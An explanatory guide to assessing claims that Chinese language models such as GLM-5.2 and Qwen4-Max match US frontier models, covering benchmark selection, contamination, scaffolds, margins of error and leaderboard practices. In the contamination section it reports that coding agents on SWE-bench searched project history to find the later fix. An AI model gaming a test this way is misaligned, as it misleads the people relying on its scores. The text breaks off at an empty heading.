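# How to assess claims that Chinese AI models match the Western frontier, and what export controls add

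## What a claim of parity says, and who has an interest in it

In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a large language model (a program that writes text and computer code on request). Within weeks, American engineers, investors and a former White House official were praising it as equal or nearly equal to the best models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading US developers. Claims of parity have followed Chinese releases since January 2025, when a model from the start-up DeepSeek set off a worldwide fall in technology shares. These claims matter to companies deciding which models to pay for, and to judging whether US limits on selling chips to China have worked. Many are too vague to check, and many of the people who make them stand to gain something.

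A developer trains a language model by having computers process enormous amounts of text and adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts that text well. Further rounds of training, called post-training, adjust the same numbers using feedback on finished tasks. Training is expensive, but a developer does it once for each version, while the model runs every time somebody uses it. The parameters stay fixed when the model runs, and chips use them to produce an answer in tokens, the word fragments providers charge for.

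The parameters are also called weights. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means that its developer, Z.ai, publishes the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over the internet. Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A frontier model is one of the most capable models publicly released at a given date, so the group changes every few months.

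Four Chinese developers feature often in discussions of parity. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In the two months after the launch, the Chinese share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 per cent, according to a RAND estimate cited in AsiaOne's *A new, inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, makes the Kimi models, and its Kimi K3 revived the debate in July 2026. Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University and is publicly listed. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models.

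### The reception of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, a day after Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, its strongest public model, to comply with a US directive that blocked foreign users (Shen, 2026, *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*). The weights followed on 16 June. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, suspected that Z.ai had picked an unusual Saturday release to benefit from researchers' irritation with Anthropic. He also thought the model was very good, and the first open-weight model that felt right to him as an agent, meaning a model that works through a long task in many steps with software tools.

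Others went further. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, wrote that GLM-5.2 was "at least" as good as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*. David Sacks, until recently President Trump's AI czar, said on a podcast that a Chinese open-weight model was now "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reports that when Elon Musk guessed China would have a rival to Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027, Z.ai's founder Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long".

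Z.ai claimed less for the model it was selling than the model's admirers did. On its code repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, the company wrote that the model "closes much of the gap" to closed models on standard coding tests. In its launch post, *GLM-5.2* (2026), it placed the model's coding ability roughly between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when using a similar number of tokens.

The rankings of the time support part of this. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from all developers, runs a benchmark called GDPval-AA, made up of professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as drawing up a stage plan for a touring band. Each model works with a web browser and a command line, and a panel of other AI models compares the results in blind pairs. The company converts wins and losses into Elo ratings, as used in chess, with human performance set at 1000. On 16 June, GLM-5.2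 had 1524 points, Claude Opus 4.8 had 1638 and Claude Fable 5 had 1818. GPT-5.5 has two figures from the same date, 1514 in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) and 1531 in the post with which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version of its overall index. GLM-5.2 was therefore ten points ahead of GPT-5.5 or seven behind, depending on the figure used.

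A ten-point difference on the conventional Elo scale hardly matters, because the higher-rated model wins about 51 comparisons in 100. Opus 4.8, rated 114 points above GLM-5.2, would win about 66 in 100 against GLM-5.2, and Fable 5 would win about 84. By this measure, GLM-5.2 had matched OpenAI's best public model but not Anthropic's.

### What "matches" leaves open

Anyone who claims that one model matches another must specify the model and version, the rival, the measure, the conditions, and the date of the comparison before the claim can be tested.

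A model's name does not always identify exactly what was tested. GLM-5.2 has two settings for how long it reasons, high and max, and most published scores come from max. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which has the same base model and differs only in post-training, according to SemiAnalysis. A verdict on "GLM-5" or "Z.ai's model" could therefore refer to several products. The same is true of American models. Claude Fable 5 is Anthropic's more restricted model Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, and when a safeguard trips, the software can pass the request to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) saw this happen in about 8 per cent of its tasks, so a small part of Fable 5's score comes from Opus 4.8.

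Sacks's claim depended heavily on the choice of rival. The phrase "currently available" excluded Fable 5, which the government had restricted at the time. Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June, days after he spoke, and the phrase then included Fable 5, which had scored nearly 300 points more than GLM-5.2 on GDPval-AA.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, has a table with 19 rows of test results. Opus 4.8 beats GLM-5.2 on 15 of them, loses on 3 and ties on 1. GLM-5.2 comes closer to GPT-5.5, beating it on 7 of the 18 rows that have scores for both. Someone who wanted to claim parity, or superiority, could pick one row as the measure and quote it accurately.

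Test conditions can reverse a result even when the models and the benchmark stay the same. Z.ai's table lists two sets of results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. With a standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and lets it take repeated steps), Opus 4.8 led 85 to 81. With the best reported scaffold for each model, GLM-5.2 led 82.7 to 78.9. The amount of reasoning also matters. Lambert mentions an agent ranking on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 was reasoning at full effort and Opus 4.8 had its reasoning switched off.

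The date of a score also matters. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its overall index on 9 June, 60 a week later, and 50 in September on version 4.3 of the index. The company had revised the tests in between. Comparing a Chinese model's September score with an American model's June score would therefore show a gap that came mostly from the revisions.

Claims of a gap go out of date in the same way. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a later edition with a new scale, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856 points in late November and the top model, Claude Opus 5.5, at 1866. The margins of error were about 26 points on either side. In June the best Chinese model was clearly behind the best American one on this benchmark, but by November their scores were too close to show which was better.

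Howard's remark, "at least as good as Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5", is too vague for anyone else to test. A testable version might be that on 16 June 2026, GLM-5.2 at its max setting scored no more than 30 Elo points below GPT-5.5 at its xhigh setting on GDPval-AA v2, with Artificial Analysis running both models. The 30-point limit, which corresponds to the stronger model winning about 54 comparisons in 100, is a choice that a careful claimant would make before seeing the results. This version is true on either of the published figures for GPT-5.5, but it would have been false if GLM-5.2 had scored 1480. The same claim about Opus 4.8 is false. These results don't refute Howard, who was describing his own use of the model and praised its speed and judgement, which GDPval-AA does not measure directly.

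### Equal in what respect

People use "parity" to mean equality on a single test, on a composite index, in users' preferences, in real work, at the same cost, or with unreleased models. GLM-5.2's results differed on each. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis with the votes and ratings in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
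|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 1524 | 1514 or 1531 | 1638 | 1818 |
| Intelligence Index v4.1 | 51 | 55 | 56 | 60 |
| Code Arena, web development (Elo from user votes) | 1593 | below GLM-5.2 | below GLM-5.2 | 1654 |
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 1266 | below GLM-5.2 | 1356 | 1587 |
| Cost per index task | $0.46 | $0.99 | $1.78 | $3.25 |

Parity on one test is the easiest kind to reach and the least informative. On FrontierSWE, a set of open-ended engineering projects that take hours, GLM-5.2 scored 74.4 and Opus 4.8 scored 75.1. On SWE-Marathon, which has even longer tasks such as building a compiler, GLM-5.2 scored 13 and Opus 4.8 scored 26. Both tests consist of long coding tasks, and Z.ai published both sets of scores, but a reader who saw only one set would misjudge how the models compare on the other test.

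A composite index hides such differences by averaging them. GLM-5.2 was nine points behind Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index as a whole, but on AA-Omniscience, the part that tests factual knowledge and hallucination, it scored 4 and Fable 5 scored 40. That gap should matter a great deal to somebody who wants a model to answer questions from memory, but perhaps not much to somebody who wants a coding assistant. GDPval-AA makes up 20 per cent of the index, and three tests of agents make up half. These weights reflect Artificial Analysis's judgement of what matters, which a particular buyer need not share.

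GLM-5.2 got its best results from users' votes. Visitors to Code Arena, who vote between two models' attempts at the same web page or application, ranked it second only to Fable 5. It came 25th in the same site's general text ranking and tenth in its agent ranking, though Mowshowitz points out that variants of the same few models took many of the places above it. He thought GLM-5.2 did worse on tests that a developer would find harder to target. Votes also reflect what people like at a glance, which is a fair part of what matters in a web page but not in a financial model.

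Real work is harder to test. The closest test of it in June was AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes as 91 tasks from simulated projects that run for several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and documents to search. All the tasks are private, so developers cannot train on them. GLM-5.2 came third, ahead of GPT-5.5, which is better evidence for it than anything in its maker's own table. A high rank does not show that a model would do the job well, though. Fable 5, which came first, met every requirement on only 3 per cent of the tasks. The rank also does not show that GLM-5.2 accepts only text. It therefore cannot inspect images of its own pages before submitting them, as the models with the best-looking documents did.

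Cost comparisons depend on whether one counts tokens or finished tasks. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.2 ran at roughly a sixth of the cost of closed American models. That is close to the ratio between the prices the programmer Simon Willison lists for a million tokens of output, which are $4.40 for GLM-5.2, $25 for Opus 4.8 and $30 for GPT-5.5. But GLM-5.2 used 43,000 tokens for an average task on the index, up from 26,000 for its predecessor. Per finished task, it cost about a quarter as much as Opus 4.8 and nearly half as much as GPT-5.5. To establish parity at equal cost, a tester would have to give two models the same budget and compare what each produced. Artificial Analysis listed scores and costs side by side, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't show how the models would compare on equal budgets.

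Finally, some claims concern models that the public cannot use. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training centre, predicted in The Nightly's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* that a Chinese open-weight model would be on par with Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* pointed out that Z.ai's comparisons leave out Fable and Mythos because Anthropic had pulled Fable and never broadly released Mythos. A Chinese model could therefore match the best public model and still be far behind the best model in existence. An American laboratory that claims such a lead with an unreleased model is asking to be trusted, just as a Chinese vendor is when it publishes scores nobody has repeated.

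### Who gains from parity, and who from a gap

Chinese vendors have the most obvious interest in claiming parity. A reputation for equalling Claude at a lower price helps Z.ai sell its coding subscriptions, which cost $12.60 to $112 a month, and appeal to shareholders. Local government also promotes Z.ai's work. Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) credits the model with "internationally leading performance" in coding and long tasks, without naming a rival or a score.

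A visible lead is worth money to American laboratories. In July, after Moonshot had released Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) observed that a cheaper model near the frontier threatens the labs' prices, their valuations and the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The headline is itself a parity claim, and a stronger one than the article's remark that Kimi need not be the best model to upset the market. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Some critics in The Standard's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* suspected them of wanting limits on open models to get rid of a competitor. A laboratory with that aim would do better to stress how strong the Chinese models are, so the labs have incentives both to claim a lead and to play it down.

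The accusation of copying fits both purposes. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. White House officials made the same accusation about Kimi K3, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). People who make this accusation concede that the Chinese model is good but deny its maker the credit. Whether the accusation is true is a separate question from whether the models perform equally well.

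Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, offers GLM-5.2 to its customers and calls the model's performance "state-of-the-art" in its documentation. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, sided with the Chinese models in the July debate. Open-weight models create demand for chips wherever people run them. Nvidia would also like to sell more in China, and Chinese success under US export controls helps it argue that the controls do not work. But Nvidia would lose if investors concluded that good models need few chips, which is roughly what they feared after DeepSeek released R1.

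Sacks is the clearest example of an American official or adviser using Chinese models' results to argue for a policy. He responded to GLM-5.2 at once by saying that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down", and he made the same argument after Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes his post, in which he wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." A few days later, when others were calling for restrictions on Chinese models, he wrote that the "Kimi Panic" had to stop and that America would go on winning if it avoided unnecessary rules. He treated the Chinese threat as grave in the first post and manageable in the second, but called for less regulation in both. The debate over Kimi also became personal. Fortune (2026) reports that the under secretary of defense, Emil Michael, called OpenAI's head of strategic futures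 a "supreme idiot" during a dispute over how to read the model's results.

An interest gives a speaker a motive to choose a flattering benchmark, a weaker rival or a convenient week, so readers should look for those choices. It doesn't change the score itself. Sacks, who wanted lighter regulation, said that GLM-5.2 was "just a tick below" Opus 4.8 and "right up there" with GPT-5.5. The GDPval-AA figures support the comparison with GPT-5.5, but they put GLM-5.2 114 points below Opus 4.8, a larger gap than "a tick" suggests. Dismissing the whole remark because of his politics would mean rejecting the accurate part too.

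A source with less at stake is not always more accurate. The DeepLearning.AI article ranks GLM-5.2 first on PostTrainBench, a test in which an agent tries to improve small language models, with 34.3 per cent to 34.1 for Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which had an interest in claiming first place, reports the same 34.3 per cent for its own model but 37.2 for Opus 4.8, which puts GLM-5.2 second.

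## What a vendor must disclose for a benchmark score to count

The two PostTrainBench scores for Opus 4.8, 34.1 and 37.2, may both be correct. A different effort setting, a later version of the test or chance could each explain the three-point difference, and a reader who has only the two scores can't tell which did. A launch table can mislead in the same way even if every number in it is correct. The vendor usually has the missing information and could have published it.

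### Choosing which tests to show

A vendor can run thirty benchmarks and publish only the best ten without misstating any score. The press can also report results selectively. In August 2026, 华尔街见闻's *Artificial Analysis榜单* reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max ranked first in the world on Artificial Analysis's Agentic Index, a sub-ranking for the use of software tools, with 55.4 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. On the version of the overall index in use by November, the same model scored 34 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59. The tests and competing models had changed in between, so the November scores don't make the August ranking wrong, but they do suggest it was a poor guide to the overall index.

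A full list of the benchmarks the vendor ran, including those where its model trailed, would expose this kind of selection. Without one, a reader can compare the new table with the vendor's previous one and look for benchmarks that have disappeared. A benchmark may be missing for an innocent reason, since vendors also drop tests that every good model now passes.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or answers, which can happen unintentionally. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard coding test, consists of 500 real bug reports from public Python projects. The fixes are also public, on a site where AI developers gather training data.

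*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) looked for signs of memorisation by giving models only the text of a bug report, without the code, and asking which file contained the bug. The best model named the right file 76 per cent of the time on SWE-bench Verified, while the best result on similar tasks from projects outside the benchmark was 53 per cent. Some of that difference may arise because the benchmark's projects are well known, and a model can learn how a popular program is laid out without ever seeing the test. Even so, a model that can locate the bug without reading the code skips part of the work that the benchmark is meant to measure.

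OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reports that leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce, for some tasks, the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. A very high score on such a benchmark is therefore suspicious in itself.

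A model can also find the answers during the test. In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that coding agents working on SWE-bench tasks, including Claude and Qwen models, had searched the project's version history and found the later fix there. Filtering the training data would not have prevented this, because the answer was in the test environment.

For mathematics, the clearest result concerns Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an older Alibaba model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave it the first 60 per cent of each question in MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems, and asked it to continue the text. It reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6 per cent of cases, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8 per cent. On problems published after the Qwen model's release, Qwen's rate fell to zero. This shows that the model had seen the MATH-500 questions,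 but not how much that raised its score. The finding also cast doubt on reports from several teams that odd training methods, even random rewards, improved Qwen's mathematics. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped.

*MathArena* (Balunović et al., 2025) avoids contamination by testing models on mathematics competitions as soon as they take place. It found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school competition that both Chinese and American vendors included in their launch tables.

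A vendor can disclose the date its training data ends, how it searched that data for benchmark tasks, and how the model does on tasks written after that date. Outsiders have to take the first two on trust, but they can repeat the test on the newer tasks.

Testers have also responded by keeping tasks secret. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its overall index in October, and benchmarks with private tasks or held-out answers make up 60 per cent of the new version, version 5. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version and 12 behind on the new one. Contamination could explain the wider gap, but so could harder tests, because Artificial Analysis changed several other things at the same time. It dropped GDPval-AA, on which Kimi had almost tied for the lead. It also cut a set of 70 research physics questions to 40 by removing those that seven frontier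 models had solved in all five attempts, which tends to spread out the remaining scores.

### Scaffolds and token budgets

Z.ai at least reported its Terminal-Bench results for both scaffolds. Tables often have only one column per model, so the reader needs to know which tools each model had, how many steps it could take and how long it could reason.

The effort setting can matter more than the choice of model. On version 5 of the index, Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 points on low effort and 58 on maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched in November, scores 43. A table that omitted the effort setting could therefore use accurate scores to show Qwen4-Max beating Opus 5.5 by eight points.

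Artificial Analysis runs agent tests in its own scaffold, Stirrup, so that every model gets the same tools. This can put a model trained to use different tools at a disadvantage. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), a coding test on private code licensed from companies, instead ranks pairs of model and scaffold, such as Claude Fable 5.1 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding program. A common scaffold is better for comparing models, while pairs are better for comparing the products people buy. A vendor can use either in a launch table if it names the scaffold, the effort setting and any limit on tokens or time for both its own model and the rival. Reporting tokens or dollars per finished task would expose most of the remaining unfairness.

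### How large a lead has to be

A benchmark is a sample of possible tasks, and a different sample would have given a different score. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80 per cent on 200 questions, the margin is about 5.5 points either way. Suppose a new model scores 83 per cent and its rival 80, a lead of six questions. If each model had been tested on a different set of 200 questions, a three-point lead would mean very little, because chance affects both scores and the margin on the difference would be about 7.6 points.

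The comparison is more precise when both models answer the same questions. An easy set raises both scores and a hard set lowers both, so subtracting one score from the other cancels out this shared luck. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If both models get the same 154 questions right and the same 28 wrong, while the new model alone solves 12 and the rival alone solves 6, the margin of error on the three-point difference shrinks from 7.6 points to about 4.1. The resulting range still includes zero. A fair coin tossed 18 times would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 6 about 24% of the time.

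A reader can do this calculation only if the vendor publishes results for each question. The same two totals could come from models that differ on 18 questions or on 60, and the margin of error is much wider with 60.

Many of the tests that launch claims now depend on have fewer than 200 questions. Terminal-Bench-Science, which counts for 15 per cent of the new Artificial Analysis index, has 70 tasks. GPT-6 Astra leads it with 63 per cent to 59 for Opus 5.5, but with 70 tasks, the margin of error on a score of 63 per cent is about 11 points. On HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 expert questions, the margin of error falls to about 3 points.

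Running each task several times reduces a score's margin of error less than the number of runs suggests. Specific Labs counts 640 runs, but these come from eight pairs of model and scaffold that each tried the same ten tasks eight times. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8 per cent of its 80 runs. Treating those as 80 separate tasks would give a margin of about 11 points. But if the model always solved some tasks and always failed the others, the repeats would add no information, and the margin for ten tasks would be about 30 points. The actual margin lies somewhere between the two, and testing on more tasks would narrow it.

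### Several attempts counted as one

A model that solves a task 40 per cent of the time has about an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in four independent tries, because the chance that all four fail is 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent. Researchers call the single-try figure pass@1 and the four-try figure pass@4. Both measures are legitimate, but it is not legitimate to compare one model's pass@4 score of 87 with another's pass@1 score of 45.

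A model that averages 40 per cent with one try per task could score anywhere from 40 to 87 per cent when it gets four tries and needs only one success. It would score 87 if it had a 40 per cent chance on every task, and 40 if it always solved two tasks in five and never solved the rest. Real results fall in between, so converting one score into the other requires the results for each task.

It matters who picks the successful try. A scorer with the answer key can see which of four bug fixes works, but a customer without one has to check all four. Some scaffolds have the model choose an answer before scoring, which is a fair feature to sell, although it uses roughly four times the tokens. For a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, the more relevant figure may be how often all four tries succeed. If each try has an independent 40 per cent chance of success, that happens less than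 3 per cent of the time.

The vendor should disclose the number of attempts, the rule for choosing among them, and whether the reported score is the average or the best of several runs. Reporting the best run inflates the score even when the test is conducted honestly. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the best of five runs will be about 3.3 points too high on average.

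### Meta's private models and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The same thing happens when a company tries out several versions of a model and publishes only the winner. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, then the best-known public ranking of language models. Visitors typed a request, saw answers from two anonymous models and voted for the better one, and the site turned the votes into ratings. The study covered about two million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025, with 243 models from 42 providers. Singh and colleagues also collected contests from the site themselves to identify models companies were testing under code names.

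Researchers found 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. The site's rules let a company withhold the results of private tests and publish only the version it liked best. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the highest score would still be about two standard deviations above their true level. To test this in practice, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies received different ratings, with other companies' models ranked between them.

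Access to the votes and requests was also uneven. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all the arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 per cent. When they added arena data to a small model's training mix, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with no comparable gain in general knowledge.

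The arena's operators disputed parts of the study. They replied that any provider could submit as many versions as it liked, and that new votes after a model's release gradually correct a lucky early score. The second reply carries some weight for a rating that has stood for months, but less for one in a launch announcement. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a Canadian developer whose models competed on the same leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the outcome. Still, the companies that gained most from these rules were American, so the checks in this section apply to Meta, OpenAI and Google as much as to Alibaba.

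### Copied rival scores and swapped versions

The figures in a rival's column can come from the rival's own launch, a public leaderboard, or the vendor's own tests. A rival's published score usually reflects its preferred scaffold, and a leaderboard score may belong to an older edition of the test. A vendor that tests a competitor's model itself has little reason to work hard at elicitation, which means getting the model to perform at its best. A note in each cell giving the score's source and date would let readers see which of these applies.

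A vendor's scores for its own model can have a similar fault. When Meta launched Llama 4, it advertised an arena rating of 1417, which ranked second. Meta disclosed in the small print that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", but most readers of the headline number would have missed this. The Llama 4 Maverick model that people could download ranked 32nd when the arena tested it.

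Alibaba's previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, is a milder case. The company announced it as a model that handles text and images, but *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out that the version with downloadable weights accepts only text, so nobody can use those weights to check a score that depends on images. In a launch table, a vendor should give the exact name and date of the version it tested and say whether customers get the same one.

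### A checklist for a launch table

1. Find the rows that the model loses. If there are none, compare the table with the vendor's previous one to see what has gone.
2. Set aside any benchmark that the vendor wrote itself, unless outsiders can run it.
3. Look for the date on which the training data ends, and for at least one test that is newer than that or private.
4. Check that the table names the scaffold, tools and effort setting for both models.
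5. Look for tokens or cost per finished task.
6. Find the number of tasks and work out the margin. Treat a smaller lead as undecided unless the vendor gives results question by question.
7. Ask how many attempts lie behind each score, who chose among them, and whether the score is an average or the best run.
8. Find the source and date of each rival score, and check whether a stronger rival was on sale that day.
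9. Match the version in the table to the version on sale.

If a vendor leaves out one of these details, the score may still be accurate, but readers should give it less weight or wait for someone else to run the test.

### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), the company claimed that the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI in performance and beats Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks. Unlike Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen4-Max launched without public weights.

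The launch post does well on the first item of the checklist. In *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, Park (2026) counted 16 benchmarks in the post and found that Qwen4-Max came first on four. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led on each of the other twelve. So Alibaba's own table supports a narrower claim than the one in the headlines.

*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) relays two sets of coding scores. On DeepSWE v1.1, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 and Opus 5.5 scored 74.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5, Opus 5.5 scored 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. The claim that Qwen4-Max beats Kimi at coding therefore depends on the test. Establishing the 1.5-point lead over Opus 5.5 would require about 6,400 tasks if each model were given different tasks, or about 1,700 if both were given the same tasks and disagreed on a tenth of them. FrontierCode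 2.0, the private coding test in the Artificial Analysis index, has 132 tasks.

Alibaba's figure for Kimi on Terminal-Bench agrees with the 67 per cent that Artificial Analysis measured in October, so its score for that rival looks fair. Its choice of Fable 5.1 as the model to beat is more questionable, because Anthropic had already released Fable 5.2, and Artificial Analysis had ranked Opus 5.5 above Fable 5.1 three weeks earlier.

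Some of the evidence in the launch post comes from tests that only Alibaba can run. *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* (杨, 2026) reports that the new model scored 52.69 on Work360, the company's benchmark of professional tasks in 26 fields, up from 47.74 for Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba also used in-house data to measure how well the base model, before post-training, predicts text in four areas. These results may fairly measure progress between Qwen models, but they can't establish that Qwen matches other companies' models.

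Alibaba disclosed more about the model itself than American laboratories usually do for a closed product. The model's backbone has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 71 billion are active for any one token, and Alibaba described three changes to the design. It also published a curve of the model's prediction error during training. Park noticed that the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 100 per cent of training, so readers cannot tell from the curve how many tokens the model trained on.

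Outsiders can still test a good deal without the weights. Anyone can buy access at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, through Alibaba's cloud or the resellers listed in *Qwen4-Max* (Schock, 2026), such as OpenRouter. A buyer can run any public benchmark, repeat it, vary the effort setting and record the cost. At the average of $3.27 per task that Artificial Analysis paid, running 200 tasks four times each would cost about $2,600. A buyer can't confirm the number of parameters, keep a fixed copy of the model in case Alibaba changes it, or run a private benchmark without sending the tasks to Alibaba's servers. Buyers can run the same tests on Claude and GPT, and face the same limits. Results from the 11 November preview version of Qwen4-Max don't necessarily hold for the model that went on sale five days later.

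*Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%* (一水, 2026) collects the first outside results, which arrived within a day. The table adds October costs from Artificial Analysis for the American models.

| Artificial Analysis index, version 5 | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 (October) | $1.27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | $3.68 |
| Qwen4-Max | 43 | $3.27 |
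| Qwen3.8-Max | 34 | $10.02 |

Qwen4-Max was 16 points behind Opus 5.5 and further behind the best models of that week, since Schock puts the Western leaders at 60 to 65. On this evidence, the broad claim that Qwen4-Max rivals Anthropic and OpenAI fails. The claim about Fable 5.1 has more support. Users of Code Arena placed Qwen4-Max sixth with 1750 points, just behind GPT-6 Astra and just ahead of Fable 5.1. On DesignArena, another outside ranking, it came fourth for slides and fifth for spreadsheets. These results were early, and they cover work in which appearance matters a lot.

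The gaps between the top Chinese models are smaller. SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language test, gave Qwen4-Max 61.61 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro 61.46 and Tencent's Hy4 61.01. It treats models within one point of each other as tied, so 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第1 中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026) reported a three-way tie for first place among Chinese models. A fixed one-point rule is cruder than a proper margin of error, but it kept Qwen4-Max's 0.15-point lead from being reported as a win.

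The claim about cost held up best. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen4-Max cost 67 per cent less per task than its predecessor, partly because it used about 105,000 output tokens per task instead of 171,000. As with GLM-5.2, the list price is a poor guide to the cost of a task. At $4.50 per million, output tokens made up only about 47 cents of Qwen4-Max's $3.27 per task. Most of the rest presumably pays for input that an agent sends again at every step. GPT-6.1 Sol, whose October score was 12 points higher, cost $1.27 per task.

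## What independent testing adds, and how DeepSeek V4 Pro fared

Alibaba had no say in the 43 points that Artificial Analysis gave Qwen4-Max, which is the main reason to trust that score more than the launch post. But an outside tester may still want to please a client or a government. Four questions help to judge how independent a test is: who pays for it, who picks the tasks, whether the tester fixed that choice before seeing any results, and whether others can repeat the work. These questions matter for the test of DeepSeek V4 Pro that a US government body ran in April 2026. The body concluded from DeepSeek's own figures that the model matched American models about two months old, but from its own tests that it matched one about eight months old.

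### Four questions about a tester

Payment can compromise a tester's independence because the client can take its business elsewhere. DeepSeek commissioned a safety test of the August version of V4 Pro from Concordia AI, which runs a platform in China for monitoring AI risks and published the results in November 2026. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Those terms remove the most direct pressure on a tester, though it may still hope for more work from the same client.

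It also helps to ask which result the client would have liked. Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous capabilities, in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models. That finding would suit a developer that wants to look safe, but not one that wants to claim its model matches the frontier.

Outside testers also prefer some tasks, perhaps coding over writing, but they have less reason than a vendor to choose tasks that suit a particular model.

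An outside tester, like a vendor, can leave out unwelcome results. In medicine, researchers guard against this by publicly registering their plans before a trial starts. If a tester only says afterward that it settled its list of benchmarks in advance, that is weaker evidence, because readers cannot check it.

An outsider needs the tasks to repeat a test, so a tester that keeps them secret to avoid contamination makes its work harder to check.

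### Running a model without its maker's help

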